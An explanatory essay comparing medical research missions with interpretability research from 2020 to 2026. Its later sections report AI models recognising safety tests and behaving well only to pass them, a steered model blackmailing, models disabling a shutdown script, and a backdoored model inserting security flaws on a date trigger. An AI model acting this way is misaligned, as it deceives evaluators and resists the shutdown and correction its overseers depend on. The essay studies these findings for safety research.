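Researchers first tried to make the body produce antibodies against gp120, a protein on HIV's surface. When that failed, they tried to train T cells to attack infected cells, and later they combined the two approaches. The table draws mostly on Shim, Rogowski and Venketaraman (2025), in *Progress and Recent Developments in HIV Vaccine Research*. The percentages for the first two trials come from *ALVAC-HIV and AIDSVAX B/E vaccination induce improved immune responses*. The infection data for HVTN 702 come from Govindan and Stephenson (2024), in *HIV Vaccine Development at a Crossroads*.

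| Trial | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VAX004, 1998–2003 | About 5,400 people at high risk, North America and Europe | 6.0% efficacy, not significant |
| VAX003, 1999–2003 | People who injected drugs, Thailand | 0.1% efficacy |
| STEP, 2004–2007 | About 3,000 people, mostly in the Americas and Australia | 24 infections with vaccine, 21 with placebo |
| RV144, 2003–2009 | 16,402 adults, Thailand | 51 infections with vaccine, 74 with placebo |
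| HVTN 505, 2009–2013 | 2,504 people, United States | 41 infections with vaccine, 30 with placebo |
| HVTN 702, 2016–2020 | 5,404 adults, South Africa | 138 infections with vaccine, 133 with placebo |
| Imbokodo, 2017–2021 | 2,636 women, southern Africa | 14% efficacy, not significant |
| Mosaico, 2019–2023 | About 3,900 people, Americas and Europe | Roughly equal infections |

A ninth trial, Phambili in South Africa, tested the same vaccine as STEP and stopped early when STEP failed. The vaccine, which used a modified cold virus to carry HIV genes, may have done harm. In STEP, uncircumcised men who were already immune to that cold virus caught HIV more often if they had received the vaccine. One proposed explanation is that the vaccine activated the T cells that HIV infects.

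RV144 is the only trial that found any protection. Its vaccine cut infections by about 31%, with 51 in the vaccine group and 74 in the placebo group, but this result depended on which participants were included. *Vaccination with ALVAC and AIDSVAX to prevent HIV-1 infection in Thailand* (2009) reports an efficacy of 26.4% among everyone enrolled, with a *p*-value of 0.08. (A *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the vaccine does nothing.) Excluding seven people who had HIV before their first injection raised the efficacy to 31.2% and lowered the *p*-value to 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Excluding them was reasonable, because no vaccine can prevent an infection that has already happened, but a result that depends on seven people out of 16,402 is fragile.

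The Thai result could also have been luck. A useless vaccine has about a 2% chance of looking this good, so if all nine vaccines were useless, the chance of at least one looking this good would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. HVTN 702 tested a version of the Thai vaccine adapted to South African strains, with extra boosters, and found no benefit. That makes luck more plausible, though the vaccines, viruses and populations differed enough that the Thai result could still have been real.

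### What makes HIV so difficult

The enzyme that copies HIV's genes makes many mistakes and doesn't correct them. As a result, the virus's surface protein differs by about 30% between the main families of HIV and by up to 20% within a family, according to Govindan and Stephenson. An antibody that stops one strain may have no effect on another. The parts that HIV can't easily change are hard for antibodies to reach, because sugar molecules cover much of the surface and the protein changes shape as it enters a cell.

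HIV also infects helper T cells, which organise the immune response, and copies its genes into their DNA. Some infected cells then lie dormant for years, undetected by the immune system. Many vaccines against other viruses can allow a brief infection that the body clears, but an HIV vaccine has very little time to act before the infection becomes permanent.

Most people who catch polio recover and are then immune to that type of the virus, so vaccine designers knew what they had to imitate. Almost nobody clears HIV without treatment, so researchers had to guess which immune response would protect people, and their animal tests were poor guides. The Imbokodo vaccine reduced infection by 67% in monkeys exposed to a laboratory hybrid of HIV and a monkey virus, but in women the reduction was only 14% (see table), a result consistent with no effect.

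Two trials published in 2021 gave researchers a better idea of what to aim for. Participants received infusions of VRC01, one of the rare antibodies that block many strains of HIV. It did not significantly reduce infections overall, but it was about 75% effective against the roughly 30% of strains sensitive to it. Those figures imply that total infections would fall by only about 23% (0.30 × 75%). A vaccine that made the body produce several such antibodies might work much better.

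Getting the body to make broadly neutralising antibodies is difficult because the right immune cells are rare and their antibodies need many mutations. Researchers now give a series of different injections, each meant to bring the cells closer to making these antibodies. In June 2026 a team that included Shane Crotty of the La Jolla Institute for Immunology reported the first success with this approach in monkeys. McCurry-Schmidt reports in *New HIV vaccine shows unprecedented success in preclinical study* that about 44% of the animals had broadly neutralising antibodies in their blood. IAVI reports in *Vaccination induces HIV bnAbs in primates, bolstering germline-targeting strategy* (2026) that more than half developed the right family of immune cells, and that people have received the first injection in early trials. The team did not test whether the monkeys were protected.

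Crotty compared the work to Apollo, which he said needs a "myriad of discoveries and inventions along the way". But in 1961 George Low's group at NASA had said that Apollo needed no invention or breakthrough. Gray (2026) expects the next trial to test whether an HIV vaccine protects people to be at least five years away.

### Drugs for the same virus

HIV drugs did much better against the same virus over the same period. In 1985 scientists at the National Cancer Institute found that AZT, a compound first made as a possible cancer drug, protected human T cells from HIV in a dish. US regulators approved it in March 1987. The virus soon became resistant, but from 1996 doctors combined three drugs, much as they had for childhood leukaemia, and American AIDS deaths fell by almost half in a year.

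HIV drug developers could see within days whether a compound stopped the virus in cells, and by the mid-1990s doctors could measure within weeks whether it lowered the amount of virus in a patient's blood. To find out whether a vaccine worked, developers had to inject thousands of healthy people and wait years for some of them to catch HIV.

Drugs can now prevent infection too. In a trial reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 women who received twice-yearly injections of the drug lenacapavir caught HIV. Such drugs have made a vaccine less urgent in places where people can get them. They have also made a vaccine harder to test, because researchers have to offer the drugs to volunteers. Because these drugs exist, the failure of the vaccine programme is a poor measure of what AIDS research achieved.

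### Gene therapy's false start

Gene therapy had a clearer target, because many inherited diseases come from one faulty gene. A working copy ought to help if doctors can get it into the right cells. In September 1990, doctors at the NIH gave modified cells to Ashanthi DeSilva, a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune deficiency. She also kept taking a conventional enzyme treatment, which made it hard to know how much the new genes had helped.

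A vector carries the gene into cells and is usually a virus stripped of some of its own genes. In the early 1990s no vector reliably reached enough cells, kept the gene working and avoided the immune system, but gene therapy trials multiplied anyway. Harold Varmus, the NIH director, who had helped find the first cancer gene in healthy birds, asked a panel to review the field. Orkin and Motulsky (1995), in *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment*, counted 106 approved trial plans and 597 people treated, with no proven benefit. Nobody had permanently corrected a genetic disease this way even in an animal.

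The panel said that researchers had oversold their results, and it wanted more basic research on vectors and on how faulty genes cause disease. It saw no sign that a lack of money was holding treatments back. The NIH was spending about $200 million a year, and companies were probably spending more. The panel advised NIH institutes to wait for better vectors before expanding their trials. Some people in industry objected, as Brown reported in *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*.

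Orkin and Motulsky's panel supported trials in patients because animal results could mislead, although people sometimes retell this as a story of a field that should have stayed in the laboratory. Mice with the cystic fibrosis mutation, for example, got blocked intestines instead of diseased lungs. Only trials in people had shown how strongly the body reacts to adenovirus, a common vector. But the panel complained that most trials were too badly designed for researchers to learn much from them.

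A reaction to an adenovirus vector killed Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer with a liver disorder, in September 1999, four days after he received it at the University of Pennsylvania. The NIH working group report *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000) then recommended changes to how the agency reviewed trials and handled reports of serious harm.

Around the same time, doctors in Paris and then London used gene therapy to treat 20 boys born without a working immune system. Most of them gained one, which was gene therapy's first clear success, but five developed leukaemia and one died. The vector that carried the replacement gene had inserted itself into the boys' DNA, usually beside an oncogene, and switched the oncogene on. Researchers worked this out quickly because cancer biologists had spent twenty years studying such genes.

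Better vectors eventually made gene therapy work. One type was made from HIV, which is good at inserting genes into cells, and another from a small virus that causes no known disease. US regulators approved a treatment for a form of inherited blindness in December 2017 and one for spinal muscular atrophy, which in its severe form usually kills children before they are two, in 2019. In the first trial of the spinal muscular atrophy treatment, all 15 babies were alive and free of permanent ventilation at 20 months, compared with 8% of untreated babies in earlier records. The difference was large enough that a trial of 15 babies could show the treatment worked.

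Gene therapy can still be dangerous. By 2024, seven of 67 boys in trials of a gene therapy for a rare brain disease had developed blood cancers. Approved treatments also cover only a small share of inherited diseases. But the field did recover from its premature start, 27 years after the first patient was treated. Researchers had known from the beginning which gene was missing, and the field recovered mainly because they improved the tool.

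### Alzheimer's disease by 2025

In May 2012 the US government published a national plan to prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's disease by 2025. Federal research spending on dementia then rose from about $500 million a year to more than $3.5 billion.

The leading theory was that Alzheimer's starts when a protein fragment called amyloid builds up in the brain. There was good genetic evidence for this. In some families, people with mutations that increase the harmful forms of amyloid develop the disease in middle age. People with Down syndrome, who have an extra copy of the gene for amyloid's parent protein, often get it early too. In 2012 researchers in Iceland found a mutation that lowers amyloid production and protects against the disease. But amyloid starts to accumulate a decade or two before symptoms appear, and nobody knew exactly how it leads to the death of brain cells, or whether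 removing it would help once that process had begun.

Companies tested one anti-amyloid drug after another for Alzheimer's, and most failed. Many had worked in mice with human amyloid genes, but these mice lose few brain cells. Brain scans could show within months that a drug was removing amyloid, but it took about 18 months and more than a thousand people to find out whether patients were thinking better, or at least getting worse more slowly.

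Lecanemab, an antibody that removes amyloid, received full US approval in July 2023. In its main trial, researchers scored 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease on a scale from 0 to 18, where higher is worse. After 18 months the untreated group had worsened by 1.66 points and the treated group by 1.21, which is 0.45 points, or 27%, less. If decline is steady, the untreated group had worsened by 1.21 points after about 13 months (1.21/1.66 × 18), so the drug delayed the disease by about five months. Doctors disagree about whether patients or families would notice the difference. About one in eight treated patients had swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms. Donanemab, approved in 2024, had a slightly larger effect in its own trial, about 0.7 points.

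At the end of 2025, no approved drug prevented Alzheimer's or stopped it from getting worse, so the country missed its goal. The antibodies suggest that the amyloid theory is partly right, since removing amyloid seems to slow the disease. But a theory can be right about a cause and still be a poor guide to treatment if doctors have to act twenty years earlier or block something else as well.

### Smallpox

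In May 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner infected an eight-year-old boy with cowpox from a milkmaid's sore. Weeks later he inoculated the boy with smallpox, and the boy did not fall ill. Nobody would allow such an experiment now, but it gave Jenner a clear answer within a couple of months, even though he knew nothing of viruses or antibodies. In 1939 a researcher found that the virus in smallpox vaccine was no longer cowpox but a different relative of smallpox.

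The World Health Organization began its intensive campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1967, with a ten-year target. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, so the campaign missed the target by less than a year. Its planners already had an effective vaccine that could survive tropical heat when freeze-dried. Smallpox was also suited to eradication because it infected only humans, almost every case had a visible rash, and survivors were immune.

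The original plan for eradicating smallpox relied on vaccinating at least 80% of each population. In Nigeria in late 1966, a team that was short of vaccine instead traced each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. The outbreaks stopped, and the campaign adopted the method widely. Field workers could tell within weeks whether it was working in a new place by checking whether new cases appeared.

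### Polio

The polio campaign started too early. In 1935 two American groups tested vaccines on thousands of children, and some caught polio and died, probably from one of the vaccines. President Franklin Roosevelt, who had been paralysed himself, founded a national charity in 1938 to fight the disease, but for another decade there was little prospect of a vaccine. Scientists believed the virus would grow only in nerve tissue, which was dangerous to put into a vaccine.

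In 1949 John Enders, Thomas Weller and Frederick Robbins in Boston reported growing poliovirus in human tissue other than nerve tissue. They had a grant from Roosevelt's charity, but the crucial experiment used tubes left over from an attempt to grow chickenpox virus. Their discovery gave manufacturers a way to produce poliovirus. It also gave researchers a faster test, because the virus visibly killed cells in the dish unless antibodies protected them. The test took days, while earlier ones had required monkeys and weeks of waiting.

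That discovery was nearly enough for a vaccine. Researchers also needed to confirm that there were three types of polio virus, and to learn that the virus passes through the blood, where antibodies can stop it, before it reaches the nerves. By 1954 Jonas Salk's vaccine was in a large field trial. Among about 200,000 vaccinated children, 33 were paralysed, compared with 115 among a similar number given a placebo. US regulators licensed the vaccine in April 1955, less than six and a half years after the work in Boston was published.

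Manufacturing was the weak point. Within weeks, vaccine batches from one company, Cutter Laboratories, turned out to contain live poliovirus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Yaqub (2009), in *Knowledge Accumulation and the Development of Poliomyelitis Vaccines*, stresses that instruments, skills and organisation helped carry knowledge from the laboratory to the field. This fits both the speed of the polio work and the manufacturing failure.

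### COVID-19

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best recent example of a successful crash programme. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine nine weeks later. In May the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which spent more than $10 billion on several vaccines at once. It paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, much as General Groves had ordered a plutonium plant before the first reactor ran. In December US regulators authorised two vaccines for emergency use.

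Most of the science was older. Coronaviruses use a protein called spike to enter cells. Spike changes shape during entry, and antibodies work best against its original shape. In 2017 researchers reported that two small changes to the protein hold it in that shape. They had studied the virus that causes MERS, a related disease, but the same changes worked for the new virus. The Moderna and Pfizer vaccines deliver messenger RNA, temporary instructions that the body's cells use to make spike. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to alter RNA so that it caused much less inflammation, and other researchers had spent years developing the fatty particles that carry it into cells.

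Several of the people who designed the stabilised spike had worked at the NIH's Vaccine Research Center, which Clinton announced in 1997 to find an HIV vaccine. American trials of COVID-19 vaccines also used networks of clinics built for HIV trials. The HIV mission missed its goal but helped with COVID-19 vaccines, much as the Virus Cancer Program had helped with HIV.

Testing was quick because the virus was spreading so fast. Pfizer's main trial began in late July, and by November the company had counted 162 cases of COVID-19 among people on placebo and eight among a similar number of vaccinated people, an efficacy of 95%. Protection against infection later faded, though protection against severe disease lasted longer. The virus was also a much easier target than HIV, since most people recover from COVID-19, which shows that the immune system can evidently beat it. Researchers have been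 testing messenger RNA vaccines against HIV in people since 2022 but do not yet have one that works.

### Theory, tool or test

The table compares the missions as of the date each effort became serious, except for polio, where it uses the date Enders published. A test counts as good only if it is quick and its results hold up in patients.

| Mission | Enough theory? | Working tool? | Good test? | Outcome |
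|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV vaccine, 1984 | No | No | No | No vaccine after 42 years |
| HIV drugs, 1984 | Partly | No | Yes | Effective combinations in 12 years |
| Gene therapy, 1990 | Yes, for single-gene diseases | Barely | Seldom | Treatments after about 27 years |
| Alzheimer's, 2012 | Partly | No | No | A few months' delay |
| Smallpox, 1967 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Eradication in under 11 years |
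| Polio, 1949 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Vaccine in 6 years |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Vaccines in 11 months |

Having a full theory of the disease at the start is the worst predictor of a mission's success. Gene therapy researchers had the clearest understanding of what was wrong with their patients, yet they took 27 years, while the smallpox campaign relied on a vaccine whose inventor could not explain how it worked. Having a working tool at the start is a better predictor, but it is partly circular, since a campaign that starts with a good vaccine has already done the hardest part. The HIV drugs are a useful case because their developers had no tool in 1984 and found one quickly by testing compounds on infected cells.

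These cases therefore differ most clearly in whether researchers had a good test. Yaqub (2015) reaches a similar conclusion from a larger set of 33 other diseases. He argues that two factors largely explain which of them have vaccines: whether researchers can safely experiment on people, and whether they have a good animal model.

A good test isn't enough by itself. For decades chemists could test in the laboratory whether a molecule blocked the KRAS protein, but they had none that did. The vaccine results also have a simpler explanation. People who survive smallpox, polio or COVID-19 usually gain some immunity, while people with HIV almost never clear it, so natural immunity had already shown that three of the four vaccines were possible.

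These seven cases are also a poor sample. They are here because they are famous and their outcomes differ, and two of them concern the same virus. The sample leaves out forgotten missions, including any that had an excellent test and failed anyway. It is also easier to call a test good after it has led to a vaccine. In 1984 a monkey experiment looked like a reasonable way to choose an HIV vaccine, and researchers needed decades of human trials to learn how little it helped them choose one.

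## Safety goals and results in interpretability research, 2020–2026

Interpretability research began without a deadline in the mid-2010s, soon after neural networks became good at recognising photographs. Researchers started looking at individual neurons to find out what the networks had learned. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI turned this into a programme called "circuits". They claimed that features are the basic units of a neural network, that connected features form circuits a person can follow, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues trace modern mechanistic interpretability to this work.

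The early evidence came from image recognition. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei recalls a neuron that responded to cars. It was connected to neurons that responded to wheels, and it combined the presence of wheels below the car with other visual clues. Amodei and Olah later left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive. They made interpretability central to the company's work.

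Language models were harder to interpret. In 2021 the Anthropic researchers found simple mechanisms for copying words and continuing patterns, but most neurons each responded to several unrelated things. They called the cause superposition, meaning that a network stores more features than it has neurons.

Two neurons, for example, can hold three features. Give each feature a direction in the plane, 120° apart: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). If only the first feature is active, the neurons produce (1, 0), and the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. A network that ignores negative readings correctly detects only the first feature. If the first two features are active together, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the network detects both, but at half strength. The arrangement works well only if few features are active at once.

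Sparse autoencoders try to undo this mixing. Training one means making the following quantity as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

Here *x* is the list of activations, *x̂* is the autoencoder's reconstruction, and *f*ᵢ (never negative) is how strongly the reconstruction uses entry *i* of the dictionary. The first term penalises errors, the second penalises using many entries, and *λ* sets the balance between them. With this method Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. The company's researchers have found features as specific as "genres of music that express discontent". But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most about 3% of them.

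### Amodei's target for 2027

By April 2025 Amodei wanted interpretability to make AI safer soon. He worried that AI systems might learn to deceive people or seek power during training. He argued that testing their behaviour is a weak defence against deception, like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. His long-run aim was a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of faults in a model, including a tendency to lie. Developers would scan the model, try to correct the fault and scan again.

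The essay also stated Anthropic's goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A news report the next day (Gülen, 2025) described the goal accurately, but its headline, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, suggested a much bigger promise than Amodei had made.

Amodei gave a slower forecast in the same essay. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. The 2027 target therefore seems to be based more on when he expected powerful AI than on how fast interpretability was advancing.

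Interpretability research had produced some practical results. In one experiment, a team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic's researchers had also begun to trace circuits in language models. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. The researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

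### Google DeepMind changes course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the company's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would instead work on specific safety problems, using whatever methods worked.

The team gave several reasons. AI models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as hints of scheming. Existing interpretability methods also worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools. And the team was disappointed by how little it and others had achieved with the ambitious approach. One obstacle was self-repair. When researchers disable part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment can give a misleading picture of what the disabled part normally does.

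Under the new approach, researchers choose an intermediate safety goal, which the team calls a North Star, and then a proxy task they can measure on today's models. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently during tests, the proxy task might be to stop a current model from doing so. A proxy can mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly reasons that it should lie. The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

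Working with sparse autoencoders had persuaded the team that proxy tasks were necessary. The researchers spent much of 2024 on the method and judged progress by the two terms in the formula above, aiming for smaller errors with fewer dictionary entries. They improved these numbers but did not know what the improvement meant, because nobody could say how small the error had to be for the features to be trustworthy. Larger autoencoders found concepts that smaller ones had missed, but a significant error always remained.

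The researchers learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that a probe built from a few readable sparse autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Using the features to make a model forget chosen knowledge also worked poorly. One outside study did find sparse autoencoders better at detecting personal information, though not when the data was only in English.

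Sparse autoencoders were still good at finding things researchers had not thought to look for. For example, they revealed that models have internal signals for whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing. Amplifying these signals made a model invent facts about unfamiliar names or claim not to know the answers to easy questions. Google DeepMind cut back its work on the method because the results did not seem to justify the effort the field was putting into it. The team had good reason to want the method to succeed, which makes its negative verdict more credible.

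### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

The team's main example of useful work came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail, and the measured rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and took the most ethical action in order to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to remove this awareness with a steering vector. The basic method is simple:

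1. Write two prompts that differ mainly in whether the situation looks like a test.
2. Run the model on both and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference, *v*, should roughly represent "this is a test".
3. Run the safety tests again, replacing the activations *h* with *h* − *αv*, where *α* controls the strength of the change.

The measured rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on finding cleaner representations of concepts. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

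Google DeepMind calls current alignment tests "highly contrived and confounded in many ways", so the 8% is a poor guide to how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. The vector might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case the researchers would have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. Google DeepMind doubts this happened but says researchers need to check for it.

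Other vectors also stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but did not lead it to blackmail anyone. The measured blackmail rate therefore depends on which vector researchers use. The audit is good evidence that the 0% was unreliable, but much weaker evidence that the true rate is 8%.

Sometimes the simplest way to explain a model's behaviour is to read its written reasoning and test a different prompt, without examining its internals. Google DeepMind did this to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers concluded from its reasoning that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the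 clearer prompt, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

### Two weeks to explore

Google DeepMind's researchers may still follow their curiosity, but with a time limit. They aim to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working. After that, they look for a proxy task that would confirm their idea, even if it only tests a prediction that a certain change will have a certain effect. If they can't find one, they should normally move on, though they may give themselves one fixed extension. Some work, such as designing new types of network, needs longer.

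The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and especially values work that would do so in two to five, in case powerful AI comes early. This limit reflects the team's scepticism about basic research. The team writes that "Basic science without clear milestones feels like fumbling in the dark."

One objection to the two-week limit is that it favours quick wins over breakthroughs, since the most important discoveries often come from undirected work. The team thinks this might be true, and its members disagree about how much undirected work to do. The team agrees that part of the field should do such work, but it expects too many researchers to choose it anyway because they enjoy it, and thinks one more researcher would usually do more good on a practical problem. It adds that researchers can keep working on a hard problem under the limit by spending two weeks on one approach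 and then trying another.

A critic disagreed in the comments on the post, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest, incremental work.

The Sonnet 4.5 audit partly supports the critic. According to Google DeepMind, it began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking a final result, but not especially helpful along the way. Another project he supervised spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the model's usual character. Google DeepMind thinks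 the researchers might never have found it if they had started with a proxy task. It attributes the success of Lindsey's group to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

### The case for full understanding

A few days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended the goal DeepMind had dropped. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was speaking for himself. He mainly argues that future AI will probably be very different from today's models, and that researchers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. He compares relying on such a method to fixing broken software by changing settings more or less at random until the problem goes away. Someone who understands the mechanism is more likely to know which changes will break the fix.

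Gao also disputes the idea that only practical tasks can provide good feedback. Researchers can test an explanation of a feature by replacing the feature's real activations with the ones the explanation predicts and checking whether the model still performs as well. They can test a circuit by disabling everything outside it.

Gao illustrates the field's progress with a circuit that researchers described in 2022. It lets a small language model complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit has more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words, and each head has 64 channels, for a total of at least 1,500. The description also leaves out another major component of the network. His group can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, around 250 times fewer parts.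 A person can often fully understand one of these smaller circuits in a day.

The new circuits also pass a slightly harder test. When researchers disable the rest of a network, they usually replace its activations with averages. Averages taken from sentences much like the test sentence can retain some useful information about the task. Gao's group took them from the whole range of text used in training, which removes more of that information.

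Gao acknowledges a major limitation of the comparison. His group trained new models from scratch, designed to have simple connections, rather than explaining an existing model. The method also cannot by itself scale to the most advanced systems. He guesses that researchers could extend it to parts of ordinary models. A more distant goal is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

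Gao admits that the strictest measures of understanding give "a score of precisely zero" to every existing method. He takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to measure progress. But if every method scores zero, researchers can't use the scores to tell which one is closest to working. They therefore have to use weaker measures and tighten them over time. Gao worries that they have little incentive to tighten them, because their results will look less impressive under stricter measures.

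One reader objected that full understanding is probably impossible because AI models absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change the answer. The reader asked how Gao's programme differs from the pragmatic one if he would settle for good but imperfect answers. The reader liked most of the research Gao described and wanted it to continue.

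Another reader gave a stronger reason to continue. If developers train a model until a simple detector stops finding harmful reasoning, the training may only make that reasoning harder to detect. A deeper understanding of the model might let developers correct the cause, and checks based on it might be harder to evade. Nobody has shown either benefit in a large model, but they would be real advantages if Gao's programme succeeded.

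### Training an AI to explain another AI

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), Jacob Steinhardt proposes an approach between those of the pragmatic and ambitious camps. He thinks the pragmatic camp is right to test its ideas on real behaviour but pays too little attention to how networks build complex computations from simpler ones. He says the ambitious camp understands this but has chosen an indirect and "potentially impossible" route. He would train a specialised AI assistant to understand the model and answer people's questions about it.

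His group's system has two parts. The first turns a model's activations into a short list of concepts. The second uses only that list to predict what the model will do or to answer a question about it. The list forces the system to put what it has learned in a form that people can inspect. The system can also improve with more data and computing power, without more human researchers.

Much of the understanding would then be in another neural network, and people would have to trust that the list of concepts was complete and not misleading. Early results with related tools are also mixed. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which tools for reading activations gave AI agents no clear advantage in investigating other models.

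### What remained unexplained in 2026

Even small networks can be hard to understand. AlgZoo, a challenge set released on 26 January 2026, consists of "uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters". A large commercial model has more than a hundred million times as many. Some of the AlgZoo networks may have been unexplained only because few people had tried, but a field close to fully understanding networks would have had little use for such a challenge.

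Even a careful explanation of a small network can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe networks trained on group operations, such as clock arithmetic and combining rotations. In 2023 researchers published an explanation of how the networks perform these operations. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different algorithm. In 2025 a third team showed that both accounts were incomplete and offered a broader explanation that covered both. Each team's explanation fit the evidence that team had collected.

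Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often claim more than their experiments can support. They use the example of a model refusing a dangerous request:

- A probe predicts from the activations whether the model will refuse. This shows that the activations contain information about refusal, but not that they cause it.
- Researchers change the activations and the model refuses more often. This shows a causal effect on the prompts they tested, but there may be other mechanisms, and the effect may disappear with a new kind of prompt.
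- Researchers say that a particular change would have made the model refuse a particular request that it actually answered. This needs stronger evidence still, and doesn't show that the same change would work on other requests.

Joshi and colleagues think the pragmatic camp needs this kind of analysis too, because success on a proxy task doesn't by itself show when a method will work elsewhere. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors, for example, often work less well on tasks that differ only slightly from the ones used to make them. There is no warning when a vector stops working. Instructing the model in the prompt also often works better than changing its internals.

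Looking inside a model can sometimes reveal what testing misses. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Researchers later found that a simple probe could predict from the models' activations when the bad behaviour would be triggered. Given a random triggered case and a random normal one, the probe would give the triggered case a higher score more than 99% of the time. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the behaviour themselves, and it is much harder to build a probe for a fault that nobody has thought of.

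It is also hard to show that a model has no dangerous mechanism. Current methods explain only a fraction of what models do, so researchers who find no sign of deception may have looked in the wrong place. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much of the model they examined. They also say many studies rely on the "largely untested" assumption that understanding a model makes it safer. The field has no widely accepted benchmarks for comparing its methods, and Barez and colleagues consider better evaluation its most urgent need.

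### A theory of how networks learn

Other researchers are more hopeful about the underlying science. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn, which they call learning mechanics, is starting to emerge. It would describe broad properties of training, such as how a model's performance improves with size, much as physicists describe the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

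One of their examples concerns the learning rate, *η*, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Suppose a single parameter is a distance *x* from its best value and the error is ½*sx*², where *s*, the sharpness, measures how steeply the error curves upward. The slope of the error is *sx*, so one training step changes *x* to

*x* − *ηsx* = (1 − *ηs*)*x*

If *s* is greater than 2/*η*, then 1 − *ηs* is less than −1, and each step overshoots the best value by more than the last, so training should fail. In experiments on real networks, however, the sharpness rises to about 2/*η* and then stays near it. Theorists can now explain that it stops there because the growing swings push the network towards regions where the error curves less steeply. They still have no full quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises in the first place.

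Some of this theory is already useful. Engineers can choose settings such as the learning rate on a small model and use them on a much larger one. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that people still train neural networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. They expect a theory of large language models to take considerable time, and think theorists can solve the main problems on their list within a decade.

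They also answer sceptics who say decades of failure show that no theory is coming. They argue that successful deep learning is fairly recent, so researchers have only lately had such rich systems to measure, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. Another objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. They think breakthroughs are more likely to come from scientists working with AI, and that people will need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems.

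Even with a complete theory of learning, researchers might not be able to tell whether a model is lying. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics, their theory of learning, to physics and interpretability to biology, and they describe interpretability as still "largely a qualitative science". Their theory would be too low-level to explain meaning on its own, but it could help interpretability researchers check their assumptions, including the old claim that different networks learn similar features. Evidence for that claim is growing, especially among larger and better models, but the amount of similarity depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

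### The 2027 target at the end of 2026

Amodei's deadline for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model is "by 2027". Anthropic has less than four weeks left if that means before the year begins, and about a year if it means by the end of 2027. Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers methods up to the middle of 2026, describe a field well short of this goal.

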